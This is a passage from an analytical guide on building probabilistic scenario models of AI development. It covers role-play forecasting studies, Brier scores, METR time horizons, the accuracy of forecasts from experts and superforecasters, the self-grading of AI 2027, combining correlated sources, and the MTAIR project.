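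Next, the builder compares sessions. Suppose there are 20, and research becomes automated in 12 of them. Rivalry escalates in 9 of those 12 (75 percent) and in 3 of the other 8 (38 percent). But in 5 of the 9, rivalry escalated before research was automated, so rivalry may have caused the automation. In the remaining 7 of the 12, rivalry had not yet escalated when research was automated, and it escalated afterwards in 4 (57 percent).

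Even that figure could mislead, since aggressive players may both automate research sooner and pick more fights. In a game, unlike in history, the facilitators can intervene. They can toss a coin before each session and, if it lands heads, announce a breakthrough that automates research at the start of turn 3. Comparing the two groups of sessions then gives an estimate of P(R | do A) within the game. If the true probabilities of R were 60 percent with the breakthrough and 10 percent without, about 15 sessions of each kind would probably be enough to detect the difference.

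### Do players behave like the people they play?

An effect seen in a game is useful only if players make roughly the choices that real governments and companies would. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes an exercise in which executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, acted out how their new competitors would behave. They ignored the result because it was so far from what they believed. One manager later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future", and that ignoring it had cost the company money.

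Green tested role-play on real conflicts whose outcomes the participants did not know. Everyone read a description and chose the most likely decision from a short list. Some people, mostly students, used their unaided judgement. Game theorists, recruited by email, could apply their expertise. The role-players, also mostly students, each played one person in the conflict and negotiated in groups, typically for up to an hour, and the group's decision counted as its forecast. Across six conflicts, role-play was right 64 percent of the time, game theorists 37 percent and unaided judgement 28 percent. Picking at random would have been right 27 percent of the time.

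*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts and left out one in which only one party had taken part. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
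| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in a steel plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq, Syria and the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play predicted the outcome more accurately than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. Finding players who resembled their characters didn't seem to matter much. In the steel case, five of the eight groups with "natural leaders" and people good with numbers in the matching roles got the right answer, as did five of the nine other groups.

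The main objection is that Green's choice of conflicts may have put game theorists at a disadvantage. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that his commentators' concerns did not threaten the conclusion, but his 2005 study gives a better answer. Green looked up the kinds of conflict that game theorists had tried to predict, and the study's three new cases were of those kinds. The game theorists' score rose to 39 percent, but role-players scored 63 percent. Green also compared the conflicts that game theorists found easiest with those they found hardest. Role-players' error rate was lower than game theorists' by about the same proportion in both groups, 49 and 45 percent.

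Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argues that the design of the first study favoured the game theorists, so the advantage of role-play is probably larger than the study found. He has a stake in this conclusion, because his earlier experiments supplied the role-play results for the first three conflicts in the table.

Those three conflicts raise a selection problem that Green's test does not address. Unaided judgement averaged 11 percent on them, below the 25 percent expected from chance, so the real outcomes were ones that most people thought unlikely. Choosing conflicts with surprising endings lowers the score for unaided judgement and leaves more room for any other method to do better. Without those three, unaided judgement averages 43 percent and role-play 66 percent, which cuts the gap from 31 points to 23. Role-play is still more accurate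 in each of the remaining five conflicts.

These experiments were very different from a game about AI. Green's players chose from a few options in an existing dispute, while players in an AI game invent their own moves over several turns, with technology that doesn't exist. Errors also accumulate over those turns. If players have an independent 62 percent chance of getting each of five decisions right, they have a 9 percent chance of getting all five right. Only one of the eight conflicts was between governments. Role-play predicted that one very well, but game theorists also got it right three times out of four. A model builder can reasonably use role-play to predict how a government would respond to one specific move, but a whole playthrough is better treated as one possible scenario.

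### Results that come from the design of the game

Players may only reproduce the assumptions that designers built into the game. If the rules declare the first team to build radically transformative AI the winner, a race is almost guaranteed. The way roles are assigned can also build in assumptions, though less visibly. When one person plays all the world's AI systems, for example, those systems can't easily have conflicting goals. A game's purpose also affects its design. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox want their game to educate and raise awareness as well as to explore the future, and a game meant to teach people about the dangers of a race has to include those dangers.

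The model builder should list the causal links already built into the rules and briefings and not count them as findings. If a link matters, the organisers can change the rule behind it in half the sessions, perhaps by scoring each government on its own citizens' welfare instead of its lead over the others. If a race still develops under the new scoring, it doesn't depend on the original rule. People who did not design or run the game should code the logs, ideally without knowing which version each group played.

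The small number of sessions is harder to fix. Even if participants chose the same response in all four RAND runs, the true frequency of that response could be as low as 47 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Smith and colleagues plan to wait for more runs before judging which policies are best. Measuring a moderate effect would take about 180 sessions, the same number as for treaties and more than four times the 43 games played of Intelligence Rising.

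Short exercises help, and RAND's need no preparation by the participants. Language models could also play some of the parts. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes research by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, on how people and conversational AI can work together. Software players could make it practical to run hundreds of sessions, but if the same model plays in all of them, its mistakes will recur, as in the simulated expert panel described earlier. The extra sessions are best for finding out which rules change the result, so that the organisers know what to test with people.

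Participants may also agree for the sake of agreeing, particularly when a facilitator wants a single recommendation by the end of the session. Private written answers before each discussion reduce this, as anonymous rounds do in a Delphi study. The log should include any objections the group overruled. Dividing people into separate groups also helps, because pressure to conform in one group can't affect the others. When Green combined the decisions of separate groups, role-play gave the right answer in seven of the eight conflicts, even though a single group was right only 62 percent of the time. A builder with two days and 50 volunteers will probably learn more about a link from ten small games than from one large one.

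## How the sources have done on questions that have resolved

Driver states and dates are fairly easy to score. For example, anyone can check whether an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Links are much harder to score, because history happens only once. The network for the five-factor example needs 15 probabilities, and the outcome at the deadline will test only five of them, one from each table, with a single observation each. If rivalry (R) escalates and research becomes automated (A), nobody will learn how likely an incident (W) was in a calm world where people still did the research.

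The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. AI systems did reach gold standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome 2.3 percent in 2022, and experts 8.6 percent:

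Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

If no system had managed it, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007. A score on one question is therefore weak evidence of skill. Averages over many questions are better evidence, but they are comparable only if the forecasters answered the same questions.

### Extending a trend

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that it completes half the time. METR's 2025 paper found that this had doubled every 207 days. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later, so the trend implied:

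60 × 2^(273/207) ≈ 150 minutes

METR's table gives 320.

METR's original estimate for Opus 4.5, on an older set of tasks, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The forecast of two and a half hours falls inside that range, which makes the miss less clear. In March 2026 METR also corrected its modelling, which cut recent values by up to 20 percent. That would still leave its newer estimate for Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 16 minutes or more, at least 1.7 times the forecast.

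The result also depends on how much past data the forecaster uses. According to the RAND Corporation's review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the more recent data already suggested that the trend might be speeding up. A doubling time of four months would have given about 280 minutes, close to the measured value. Someone using a trend for a driver should run the model with both the long-run and recent rates, because a single fitted line hides the choice between them.

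### Experts and superforecasters

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests exam knowledge, and QuALITY tests reading of long texts.

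| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Average Brier score, treating each as yes/no | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Both groups did far worse on these four questions than someone answering 50 percent every time. The experts did better than the superforecasters on these but worse on the climate questions, so the results don't establish that experts are better forecasters. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of CO₂ in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected more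 progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favors such rules. However, the no-change rule would have missed all four AI results in the table. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

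People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term catastrophe, so a builder can't use accuracy scores to choose whose probability of large-scale harm (H) to adopt.

The institute's newer panel has also been too cautious about AI so far. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set has only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The 95 percent confidence interval for five out of 15 runs from 12 to 62 percent, so the score is a rough guide to the underlying ability.

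In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest task that any model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. This is a stricter version of METR's measure, and the best value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The question has not resolved, so this is only a warning sign that the forecasts were too low. But if the horizon kept doubling even at the old rate of once every 207 days, it would reach almost 7 hours by the end of December, about twice the experts' median.

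### Written scenarios and models

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario's figures for 2025. It estimates how fast reality moved towards each figure compared with the scenario, where 100 percent means on schedule and 50 percent means half as fast. It puts the overall pace at about 65 percent. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers less informative about progress. Self-grading warrants some suspicion, although the project chose the less favourable figure here.

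The results behind the average varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than forecast. The horizon for coding tasks advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the path the project had published, which contained an error. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas its authors now think the lead among top US companies was zero to two months. This miss could matter more to a scenario model than any benchmark score, since CFG, for one, treats the size of the leader's advantage as a core driver.

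Some of the correct qualitative predictions were easy to make. The authors admit, for example, that their description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

A scenario can be a good guide and still get many details wrong. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, knowing that more detail makes any story less likely. If a story has twenty independent details, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 12 percent. Grading the pace of each driver is therefore fairer than asking whether the whole story came true.

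*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed exceptions. The 2021 scenario put US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. Both predicted dates were too late, as in the superforecasters' errors on AI. The scenario also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't arrive. A neutral grader would list every claim in the 2021 text before checking any of them, so that less memorable failures were not overlooked.

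Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" is closer to a scenario model, because it combines several drivers into a date for advanced AI. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on it. Cotra's estimates of how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy were close. Her estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result, was far too low, and this made the forecast wrong despite the two good estimates. She assumed 30 percent a year, which compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement over five years. The retrospective puts the real figure at 200 percent, which compounds to 243-fold. Cotra had said she was least sure of this driver, and a model builder could use such an admission to decide which input to vary most.

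### The same questions, answered twice

Sources can be compared fairly only on questions that more than one of them answered. For 2025, two questions nearly meet this standard, because a survey by the AI Digest, an online publication, asked 421 people about some of the quantities in *AI 2027*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written jointly with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, gives the results.

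| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
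| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey and the scenario both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 percent by the middle of the year, when the best score was 74.5 percent. A forecast of no change from 72 percent would have been closer. The survey's median forecast for the end of the year was 7 points too high, slightly closer than a no-change forecast, which would have been 9 points too low.

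Part of this error may come from the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems found at least 82 (59.4 percent) with tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16 percent of the whole set, so a perfect programmer might score only about 84 percent. That isn't a firm limit, since Epoch AI found that models had together solved 87 percent of the problems.

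The scenario's revenue forecast was 10 percent too low and the survey's was 47 percent too low, but the scenario's covered only the leading company, while the survey's covered three companies combined. The scenario also came out in April 2025, while the survey gave its respondents an OpenAI figure from the previous August. If the survey had used an up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion, the tripling that optimistic respondents expected would have produced a forecast of $19.2 billion, still far too low. These two comparisons don't show that scenario writers forecast better or worse than a crowd.

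Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. They gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50 percent on every question. OpenAI abolished its persuasion category during the year, so the question about persuasion could not resolve.

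Workshops and games have nothing to set beside these results, because the role-play tests described earlier asked nothing about AI progress.

### Forecast dates that keep moving

Forecasting platforms have a good record on short-term questions, but their best-known AI question is still open. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the median Metaculus date for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In late July, the median date on Metaculus's own list of AGI questions was October 2032.

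Nobody can call this revision an error until the question resolves. If AGI arrives in 2070, the 2020 forecast will have been right and the later ones wrong. Still, a forecaster who can predict that next year's estimate will be earlier should already have moved today's estimate. A shift of 37 years in one direction suggests that the crowd reacted too slowly, unless the news kept surprising everyone in the same way. The makeup of the crowd may also have changed as more people joined.

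Extending the trend in the revisions would be unwise. Kokotajlo's date moved the other way in late 2025, from about 2027 to about 2030.

The RAND review is more sceptical about specific dates than about the general shift towards earlier ones. It rates point estimates as weak evidence because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, and forecasters who are well calibrated about next year's benchmark scores may not be well calibrated about an unprecedented event. It also cites an analysis of 95 older predictions, in which experts' dates looked no different from non-experts'. The human reviewers found wrong citations and overstated claims in the drafts that language models wrote for the review. They say they checked every reference, but a model builder who needs a number from the review should look it up in the original source.

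### Few questions, shared causes and remembered successes

Small samples can make a ranking change within weeks. On the preliminary leaderboard of ForecastBench, which compares AI and human forecasters, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters' median in March 2026. By April, after more questions had resolved, only one was. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) calls the change noise. Its publisher, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that explanation.

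Results on related questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent results. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023). But faster progress in language models makes all four more likely. If the other three were certain to happen whenever an AI won Olympiad gold, the chance would be 2.3 percent, or 1 in 43. The implied chance is somewhere between these figures, so the results are good evidence that superforecasters underestimated one common driver, progress in language models. The results are much weaker evidence about the superforecasters' judgement on rivalry or treaties.

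*2025 in AI predictions* includes failed forecasts as well as successful ones, which helps correct for people's tendency to remember the forecasters who were right. It rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 "mostly false". Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year, and it didn't. The verdicts are harsh on people who gave probabilities. One person gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical questions, and the verdict is "false". But 60 percent forecasts should fail four times in ten, and this one has a Brier score of 0.36, where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

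### Forecasts that alter what they predict

Forecasts can change the outcomes used to score them. The RAND review gives the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a planning target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since firms knew they would fall behind if they missed the target. Trend extension may therefore have a good record partly because industries were trying to keep to the trend. AI benchmarks could work the same way, because developers train their models to do well on the popular ones.

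A warning can have the opposite effect and help prevent the harm it forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives large-scale harm a 40 percent chance, the forecast alarms governments into signing a treaty, and no harm follows. The forecast scores 0.16, which is worse than the 0.0025 of a complacent colleague who gave 5 percent, although listening to the colleague would have made nobody safer. The forecaster could avoid this penalty by making the 40 percent conditional on there being no treaty, but the treaty would then cancel the question and the useful warning would receive no score.

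The RAND review says that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and so may speed up AI development, while pessimistic ones may slow it, but nobody knows by how much. A forecast that few people read, such as one survey respondent's guess about FrontierMath, probably has no effect. *AI 2027* had many readers in the industry and government it describes who could have acted on it, so its later predictions are a less reliable test of its accuracy than its early ones.

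### Does a correct outcome confirm the link behind it?

*AI 2027* depends on a feedback loop in which AI that can do longer coding tasks speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. By the more favourable of the two measures, coding horizons were on schedule at the end of 2025, but the authors judged that the speed-up in research was behind schedule. The coding result alone therefore doesn't show that coding ability speeds up research as much as the scenario predicted.

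The speed-up is hard to measure. The scenario predates the publication of a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was therefore too high. One of the graders adds, in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, that the low score mostly reflects this revision to the starting level rather than slow growth since. Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed, but that was a survey, and coding is only one part of research. The link between coding horizons and the speed-up may hold with a longer delay, or only once AI can do nearly all of the work. The correct forecast of coding horizons does not show which of these is true.

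An outcome supports a link only if it would have been less likely without that link. Take the link from automated research (A) to incidents (W), and suppose a rival model says that rivalry (R) causes both. The earlier figures had automated research adding 35 percentage points to the chance of an incident and rivalry adding 10 directly. Assume a chance of 10 percent with neither, and let the rival model give 50 percent whenever rivalry escalates and 10 percent otherwise. A builder who starts out undecided would update like this after seeing an incident:

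| World in which the incident happens | Chance if the link exists | Chance in the rival model | Belief in the link afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research and escalating rivalry | 55% | 50% | 52% |
| Automated research, no escalation | 45% | 10% | 82% |

In the first world, both models predicted the incident almost equally well, so it hardly changes the builder's mind. In the second, the incident is strong evidence for the link because the rival model doesn't explain it well.

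## Building one model from several sources

The five-factor example combines definitions, base rates and causal claims from people who answered different questions in different years. In a single diagram, these parts all look equally well supported, so the builder should label each one with its source, its date, the kind of claim it supports and what would overturn it. In the table, "unconditional" marks a claim about how likely a driver is overall.

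| Part | Source | Claim it supports | Date | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, rivalry | CFG | Definition only | April 2025 | Trade conflict and state-funded racing move separately |
| A, automated research | METR's time horizons | Unconditional, from a trend in an indicator | January 2026 | Horizons keep growing but research does not speed up |
| W, serious incident | Facilitators of Intelligence Rising | Unconditional, "substantial" but no figure | 2025 | Years of wide AI use without a serious incident |
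| T, agreement | Three of seven arms treaties | Unconditional, probably too high | 1968–2017 | A count that includes failed negotiations |
| H, large-scale harm | The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration | Unconditional, for existential catastrophe only | 2023 | Forecasts of lesser harms |
| R raises A | Builder's assumption | None | None | Trade barriers slow research more than fear of losing speeds it up |
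| R raises W | CFG | Interventional, direction only | April 2025 | Developers test for just as long when rivals are close |
| A raises W | Builder's assumption | None | None | AI speeds up testing as much as development |
| R lowers T | Builder's assumption | None | None | More cases like the 1963 test ban, which rivals signed |
| W raises T | Cuban Missile Crisis and the test ban | Interventional, direction only | 1962–63 | Governments respond to an AI incident by blaming each other |
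| A raises H | CFG | Interventional, direction only | April 2025 | Alignment methods keep working on AI too advanced for people to check |
| T lowers H | CFG | Interventional, direction only | April 2025 | Development moves to countries outside the agreement |

None of these sources gives the strength of any link. They support the direction of four links, and three others are only assumptions. The strengths in the running example are invented, so a real project would have to get them from experts. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using conditional forecasts to elicit experts' existing mental models, especially on long-run questions where markets perform poorly. The builder would still need to ask about interventions separately. The sources for A, W, T and H serve only as checks.

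Labels also help the builder notice definitions that don't fit together. CFG counts research as automated once AI agents could speed up the whole process threefold, even if nobody uses them that way. But in the five-factor example, automated research causes incidents because new systems arrive faster than people can check them, which can't happen if the capability isn't used. Adding "in use" to the definition would fix this. CFG also defines an agreement as one that binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, and restricts the development of AI above some threshold. The accident-reporting convention adopted six months after Chernobyl is therefore a poor guide to how soon such an agreement could come.

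Model builders should take numbers from the source that first published them. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a student thesis, lists probabilities for the six steps in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The chapter gives the combined risk as about 5 percent, but its six figures multiply to 6.4 percent, so a model that used them would not reproduce the chapter's own total.

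### Which input deserves the most work

The answer depends on what the model is for. Take the smaller example used earlier for conditional markets, with only an incident, an agreement and harm. An incident has a 20 percent chance, and the agreement halves the risk of harm whether or not there is an incident. Adding up the four combinations gives the total chance of harm:

P(H) = 0.12 × 10% + 0.08 × 20% + 0.04 × 1% + 0.76 × 2% = 4.4%

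The table shows the results when the builder changes one input at a time. The last column is the difference, in percentage points, between blocking the agreement and imposing it.

| Change | P(H) | Benefit of imposing the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 2.8 |
| An incident is 40% likely, up from 20% | 6.8% | 4.6 |
| The agreement cuts harm by 10% instead of half | 5.4% | 0.6 |
| An agreement follows 30% of incidents, down from 60% | 5.0% | 2.8 |

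With these changes, the forecast depends more on the driver, and the policy conclusion depends more on the link. An insurer estimating the likelihood of harm should therefore refine its estimate of the chance of an incident, while a government considering an agreement should refine its estimate of how much the agreement would reduce harm. The chance that an incident leads to an agreement also matters to the insurer, but it doesn't affect the benefit of imposing an agreement, because the agreement would then be in place regardless of what normally brings it about.

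Suppose the government considers an agreement worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of harm by at least 1 percentage point. An agreement that halves the risk meets this threshold however unlikely an incident is, because even with no chance of an incident it would cut the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. But at the original 20 percent chance of an incident, the agreement falls short if it cuts the risk by less than about 18 percent of its original level. A forecast of incidents, however good, can't show whether the agreement would reduce the risk by that much.

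These results also depend on how far the builder moves each input. Cutting the agreement's effect to a fifth is a bigger change than doubling the chance of an incident. Halving the effect instead gives a forecast of 5.0 percent and a benefit of 1.4 points. The forecast still depends more on the driver, and now the benefit does too, because halving the effect changes it by 1.4 points and doubling the chance of an incident changes it by 1.8. The government should still work on the link first, because if only one of the two inputs is wrong, only a weaker effect could take the benefit below its 1-point threshold. In a real model, the builder should vary each input across the range its source allows, or across a very wide range if a link has no source.

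### Agreement among related sources

CFG supplies four of the twelve rows in the first table, so one mistake in its view of AI competition could affect several parts of the model. Adding more reports would help less if they share the same mistakes. By the formula used earlier for the simulated expert panel, n sources whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent sources.

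Five sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent sources. Ten more of the same kind raise that only to 1.6, and the total can never exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, however many are added. Adding a single source with unrelated errors to the first five raises the total to about 2.5, provided the builder gives it around 40 percent of the weight. If all six sources are weighted equally, they count as only 2.

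Scenario projects can pick up each other's errors in many ways. CFG's reviewers included Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Jeff Alstott of RAND, as well as the two *AI 2027* authors. Its staff joined the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group whose members criticise one another's scenarios. CFG borrowed from *AI 2027* and also took a baseline for progress on the research benchmark RE-Bench from Metaculus, where the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 1.21. CFG's Take-off scenario uses the same figure. The best score that year was 1.13, so the forecast and the scenario were both 0.08 too high.

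Sharing drafts probably improves each scenario, since reviewers catch mistakes, but it makes agreement between the finished scenarios less informative. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* similarly warns about counting the arguments for a position, because their assumptions nearly always overlap.

Nobody has measured r for these projects, so 0.6 is only an illustration. The correlation also varies from one input to another. Two scenarios may use the same dataset for computing power but rely on separate judgments about treaties. The builder can at least trace each important claim through the sources to its origins and count how many are distinct.

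### When sources disagree about a number

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of three debates about AI risk, separates several kinds of disagreement. People can update forecasts as evidence accumulates and narrow causal disputes through research and critical tests, but disputes over definitions or values need translation or negotiation. A builder should therefore settle definitions before combining any numbers. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a workshop where participants found that forecasts of "AGI", "transformative AI" and AI with the planning ability and strategic awareness to take over were not interchangeable. Researchers even disagree about which would come first. An average of the three dates would not be a forecast of any of them. The builder should also use only the latest forecast from each source, because the forecaster no longer holds the earlier ones.

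If two current sources answer the same question differently, averaging them is a good default. Suppose a forecasting platform puts the chance of an incident at 20 percent, while the earlier figures for rivalry and automated research imply 10 + 0.4 × 35 + 0.3 × 10 = 27 percent. The average, 23.5 percent, gives a 4.8 percent chance of harm, compared with 4.4 or 5.2 percent from using one figure alone, so the choice makes little difference here. Some evidence also supports averaging, since taking the median clearly improved accuracy in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

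Averaging is much harder to justify when the sources are far apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the two camps ended with median probabilities of 20 percent and 0.12 percent for an existential catastrophe. The plain average is about 10 percent, while averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 1.7 percent. The two results differ sixfold on the same evidence, and neither camp believes either one.

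An average can also hide that a decision depends on which source is right. If one source estimates that the agreement would cut harm by half and another estimates 10 percent, the average of 30 percent implies a benefit of 1.7 percentage points. That passes the government's 1-point test, although the second source's estimate implies a benefit of only 0.6 points. A government that has to decide today could reasonably use the average, but if it has a year to spare, it should use that time to find out which source is right.

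*A model based approach to AI existential risk* notes that one AI expert can give an event a 15 percent chance and another 80 percent, a gap that would be unusual between two weather forecasters. Its model keeps the spread between experts separate from each expert's own uncertainty about the outcome. Modelers can do much the same with a simpler model by running it once with each expert's figure and reporting all the results next to the average.

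### When sources disagree about the graph

The five-factor example has an arrow from rivalry (R) to automated research (A), but CFG's reasoning implies one from A to R. Both graphs can reproduce the earlier figures exactly, with rivalry escalating in 30 percent of futures, automated research in 40 percent, and both in 24 percent. Both also predict an incident in 27 percent of futures. Their predictions differ once someone intervenes to change rivalry or automated research.

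Suppose diplomats keep rivalry from escalating. In the model where rivalry drives research, this lowers the chance of automated research from 40 to 23 percent and the chance of an incident from 27 to 18 percent. In the model where research drives rivalry, the chance of automated research stays at 40 percent and the chance of an incident falls only to 24 percent.

The builder can't average the graphs by drawing both arrows, because the arrows would form a loop, which a Bayesian network cannot contain. Splitting the drivers by date would avoid the loop, but it would create a third theory about the world, with its own effect strengths and delays to estimate. It is better to run the rival models separately. Anyone who needs a single figure can then weight the results by how likely each model seems, perhaps reporting a 6-point benefit if both seem equally likely.

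Keeping the models separate also shows what evidence to look for. For example, if a change of leader calmed relations for reasons unrelated to AI, and automated research then slowed down, that would favour the first graph. Another 27 percent forecast of incidents wouldn't help choose between the two.

The drawback is that the number of rival models grows quickly. Each disputed pair of drivers can have an arrow in either direction or no arrow, so five disputed pairs allow up to 243 graphs before the builder rules out loops, too many to examine. The builder can drop any graph that no source defends, then any that leads to the same decision as one already on the list. If diplomacy needed to prevent only 2 points' worth of incidents to be worthwhile, both graphs above would lead to the same decision, to pursue it, and the builder would not need to settle the dispute yet.

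### Modeling Transformative AI Risks

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to map the disagreements about catastrophic AI risk in one large model, building on a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. In *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, David Manheim (2021) describes the model as a map of hypotheses and cruxes, which the team also planned to turn into software that accepts probabilities as inputs. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the first year, and many of the team were volunteers.

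*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, describes a model based on a literature review and discussions with experts. The model begins with analogies and general beliefs about AI, then covers possible routes to high-level machine intelligence and how quickly capabilities might advance. Later parts cover whether trained systems develop goals of their own, how safety research might help, and finally the ways people could lose control. Each part is a smaller diagram, so a reader can look at the overall structure before the details.

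An arrow in MTAIR means that information about one factor changes the probability of another. Some arrows represent causes, but many do not. A model builder who borrows a link from MTAIR should therefore label it conditional until someone has checked whether intervening on the first factor would change the second.

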